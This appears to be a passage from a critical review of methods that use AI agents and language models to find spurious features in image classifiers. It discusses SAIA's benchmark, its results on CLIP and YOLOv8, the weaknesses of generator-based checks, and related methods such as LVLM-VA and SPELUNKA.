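$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if there is no bird} \\ O(x) & \text{if there is a bird on a beach} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if there is a bird elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

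where $O(x)$ is the object detector's score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reliance.

This formula comes from the poster, and the paper describes $\alpha$ inconsistently. Its main text multiplies the score by $\alpha$ but also describes a higher $\alpha$ as stronger reliance, which is contradictory. An appendix lists $\alpha = 1$ as "no discount", with high accuracy, but then reports that accuracy collapses above $\alpha = 0.5$. In the poster's formula, $\alpha = 0$ means no discount, so the appendix's 1 is probably a mistake for 0.

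The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. At 0.9, a bird away from the beach scores at most 0.1, no more than a picture without a bird can score. Classifiers often learn a weaker reliance. The COCO classifier that relied on people, for example, still recognised 41% of the tennis rackets when no people were present. So 0.5 is probably closer to what an auditor would encounter.

The 18 kinds of reliance cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state (such as an open umbrella), and whether the people in the picture are male, female, young or old. About 30 of the classifiers reverse a stereotype. For example, an apron classifier gives higher scores to pictures with men. Not all of these attributes are spurious features in the usual sense, since a bus's colour is a property of the bus itself.

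The benchmark also leaves out two important cases. None of the classifiers gives a high score when the object is absent, so the benchmark contains no harmful spurious features. SAIA's check wouldn't find those either, because all 20 of its pictures are supposed to contain the object. Every classifier also has a planted reliance, so the results can't show how often SAIA would report a reliance in a classifier that has none. This matters because SAIA is instructed to "reveal biases".

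### How well SAIA recovers the planted attributes

The main measure is the predictiveness score. For each conclusion, Li and colleagues generate ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low, then calculate the share of the 20 that the classifier scores as expected. If nine of the first ten score high and seven of the second ten score low, the score is 0.8. A conclusion unrelated to the classifier's behaviour would get about 0.5.

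SAIA's average score rose over successive rounds at both strengths and approached the score of the true descriptions. SAIA scored clearly higher than a method that only describes the highest-scoring pictures, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model but no check, and the best of ten such agents. Its scores on the classifiers that reverse a stereotype were lower but also rose over the rounds.

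SAIA has part of this advantage because it revises its conclusion until it scores well on a very similar measure. Only the best-of-ten comparison gives the competing method a similar benefit, since the researchers picked the best of the ten by predictiveness score. In a more independent test, GPT-4 received the true description and two candidates, and chose the candidate closer in meaning. It chose SAIA's in about 60% of comparisons, a modest improvement over the 50% that would mean no difference.

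Li and colleagues also built ten classifiers that depend on two attributes, such as wooden benches and beach settings. Five give a high score only when both attributes are present, while the other five need just one of them.

| Classifiers | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes required | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both attributes required | MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
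| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Either attribute enough | MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The check helps when a classifier requires both attributes. If the agent concludes only "wooden", wooden benches away from the beach will score low and reveal the mistake. When either attribute is enough, a wooden bench scores high anywhere, so the check can pass even if the agent has found only one of the attributes. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops too early for this reason, but this can't explain the three cases in which it found neither attribute. In one case, it reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings, probably because such benches are often wooden. The success rates of 80% and 20% are very imprecise because there were only five classifiers of each type.

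### Teachers in classrooms, pedestrians on crosswalks

Li and colleagues then used SAIA on two models trained on real data: CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector for self-driving cars. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 detects cyclists better from behind or at a 45-degree angle, and pedestrians better on crosswalks.

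To check these findings on real pictures rather than generated ones, the researchers collected pictures with and without each attribute. The table shows the average score for pictures with the attribute, then, after the slash, the average for pictures without it. CLIP's scores measure a picture's similarity to a text and aren't comparable with YOLOv8's.

| Model | Object | Generated pictures | Real pictures |
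|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP | Scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP | Wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8 | Cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences are in the expected direction. For CLIP, they are smaller on real pictures, and the one for wine glasses is almost zero. The paper doesn't report how many pictures each average covers or how much the scores vary, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be noise.

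The differences for YOLOv8 are much larger on real pictures, which is harder to explain. In those pictures, pedestrians away from crosswalks may also be smaller or partly hidden, which would legitimately lower their scores. The poster's version of the pedestrian finding combines "side-view walking poses" with urban crossings, so even the generated pictures may not separate the effect of the crosswalk from that of the pose. A better test would edit the crosswalk out of photographs and leave the pedestrians unchanged.

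### A check that shares the agent's weaknesses

SAIA depends heavily on its image generator, both to test hypotheses and to check the conclusion. Li and colleagues tested how well it handles a faulty generator by replacing the agent's text with an empty prompt in half of the calls, so that the generator drew something unrelated. The agent detected the problem in 80% of these cases and either changed its approach or ignored the pictures. Sometimes it edited a real photograph instead.

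Another experiment used a deliberately biased image generator to test SAIA on a tie classifier that gives higher scores to ties worn by men. When SAIA requested "a person", the generator drew a man in a fixed share of cases, from 0% to 100%, and a woman in the rest. SAIA found the classifier's bias every time, but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. This makes sense, because if every tie is on a man, the scores can't show that the wearer's gender matters.

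These faults are fairly easy to notice, but others are subtler. If the generator tends to draw pedestrians larger on crosswalks than elsewhere, a detector that responds only to size would appear to rely on crosswalks, and testing it on new pictures from the same generator would repeat the mistake. The generated edits in counterfactual methods carry a similar risk. The problem is likely to be worse for X-rays and other images that general-purpose generators draw poorly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that rare concepts are a weakness.

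Repeated checks also give a wrong conclusion more chances to pass. If a conclusion has nothing to do with the classifier's behaviour, at least 14 of 20 pictures will still match it about 6% of the time. The chance of this happening at least once in four independent attempts is about 21%. SAIA's check uses a different threshold, but the same reasoning applies, so the final conclusion needs a test on new pictures, preferably real ones.

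The agent's expectations may help it on the benchmark more than they would in practice. Its instructions suggest settings and demographic traits as possible biases and give a preference for white dogs as an example. Nearly half of the benchmark concerns people's sex or age, and most of the rest concerns colours and settings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, warn that agents can reproduce known findings from memory or by informed guessing. They studied agents that explain a model's internal components, but an agent could also guess that a suit classifier prefers men. Li and colleagues' results on reversed stereotypes show that SAIA does more than guess. Another useful baseline would be a language model that guesses the attribute from the class name alone.

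Planted attributes are also easier to describe than many learned ones. Each has a short name that another model can recognise. A network may instead learn to respond to a texture or a faint colour cast that neither the agent nor the generator can express well.

Later work suggests agents still have limits. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents searched a language model for the internal features that best represent a given concept. They came close to experts at finding features that separate the concept from similar texts, but did much worse at finding features that steer what the model writes. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to name visual concepts and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds.

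Other recent systems use language models in a more fixed sequence. *BiasEdit* (2026) has a model extract attributes from the pictures in a dataset, then edits pictures to create exceptions to the correlations it finds. In *UNMASK*, a language model proposes suspicious patterns in texts and writes a small true-or-false test for each, which makes it easy to find the texts that contain it. With pictures, another fallible model usually has to decide whether an attribute is present.

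### Starting from a description of the class

*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called LVLM-VA, in which a person first writes a short description of how to recognise each class. Software then makes saliency maps for some of the training pictures and divides the highlighted areas into regions. A language model, the Critic, receives each picture with its regions and the description, and generates an explanation of which regions are relevant. A second model, the Judge, turns the explanations into yes-or-no verdicts, which become masks for retraining the classifier.

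To limit the work, the method examines only the pictures on which the classifier is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn. In a test, Koebler and colleagues added left and right tags to half of the X-rays of healthy knees and 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. Of the pictures the method selected, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% in a random selection.

| Language model | Flagged regions that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy after retraining |
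|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The newer model did best, so SAIA's results, which came from a 2024 model, may understate what current agents can do. In the first row, retraining helped even though most of the flags were wrong, so a successful repair does not prove that the detection was correct. In a separate study, 18 people with a data-science background agreed with the choice of regions 88% of the time.

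With LVLM-VA, a doctor does not have to mark pixels but must be able to describe what distinguishes the classes. Koebler and colleagues note that experts often recognise a pattern intuitively and may find it hard to describe. The method also never edits an image to confirm that the classifier uses a flagged region, so it has the same weaknesses as saliency maps.

### Extracting candidates from captions

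Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, need neither class descriptions nor labels. Their method examines models such as CLIP when they rank pictures by how well they match a text. One model captions every picture, and a language model extracts the objects and properties that the captions mention. For each of these entities $e$, software computes

$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

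where $p_{\text{top}}$ is the entity's share among the highest-ranked pictures and $p_{\text{all}}$ is its share in the whole collection. When AIMv2, a model similar to CLIP, ranked portraits by how well they matched "person", Asian women were over-represented by 18.7 percentage points. The researchers compared 15 such results with a second collection of faces, and 14 pointed in the same direction.

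Captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these need not reverse the result. If the captions mention an entity in a share $t$ of the pictures that contain it and a share $f$ of those that don't, the expected difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}(e) = (t-f)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e)$$

This has the right sign whenever $t$ is greater than $f$. However, the proof assumes that $t$ and $f$ are the same for the highest-ranked pictures as for the rest. If the captions mention smiles more often in well-lit portraits, and those portraits rank higher, smiling may appear over-represented when it isn't.

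Unlike SAIA, SPELUNKA doesn't test its candidates by changing pictures, so smiling could be over-represented because the model responds to smiles or to something that accompanies them. The method is therefore better suited to proposing candidates than to showing that the model relies on them. It also misses anything the captions leave out, which probably includes most faint or unusual features.

### The cost of a run and the work left over

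SAIA replaces much of the human labour with computing. Ten rounds cost about $3 in language-model fees, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics card. At two to four rounds per class, analysing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost roughly $600 to $1,200 and take 330 to 1,330 hours of computing. The crowd judgements for Salient ImageNet cost about $2,500 and took 310 hours of human work.

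Someone would still have to read the agent's conclusions, which at one minute each would take about 17 hours for 1,000 classes. One researcher judged the components for Spurious ImageNet in 13 hours, so SAIA may save no human time over that method, although its conclusions come with experiments and can cover attributes that have no location in the picture. A person also has to check the generated pictures for flawed edits that the agent may have missed, and find real photographs to confirm any important result.

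Li and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether a reliance is undesirable. YOLOv8's reliance on crosswalks is easy to judge, because a self-driving car must also detect people who cross where there is no crosswalk. CLIP's reliance on classrooms is harder to judge. A teacher standing in a park may not look like a teacher, so the classroom may be the best evidence available in a picture.
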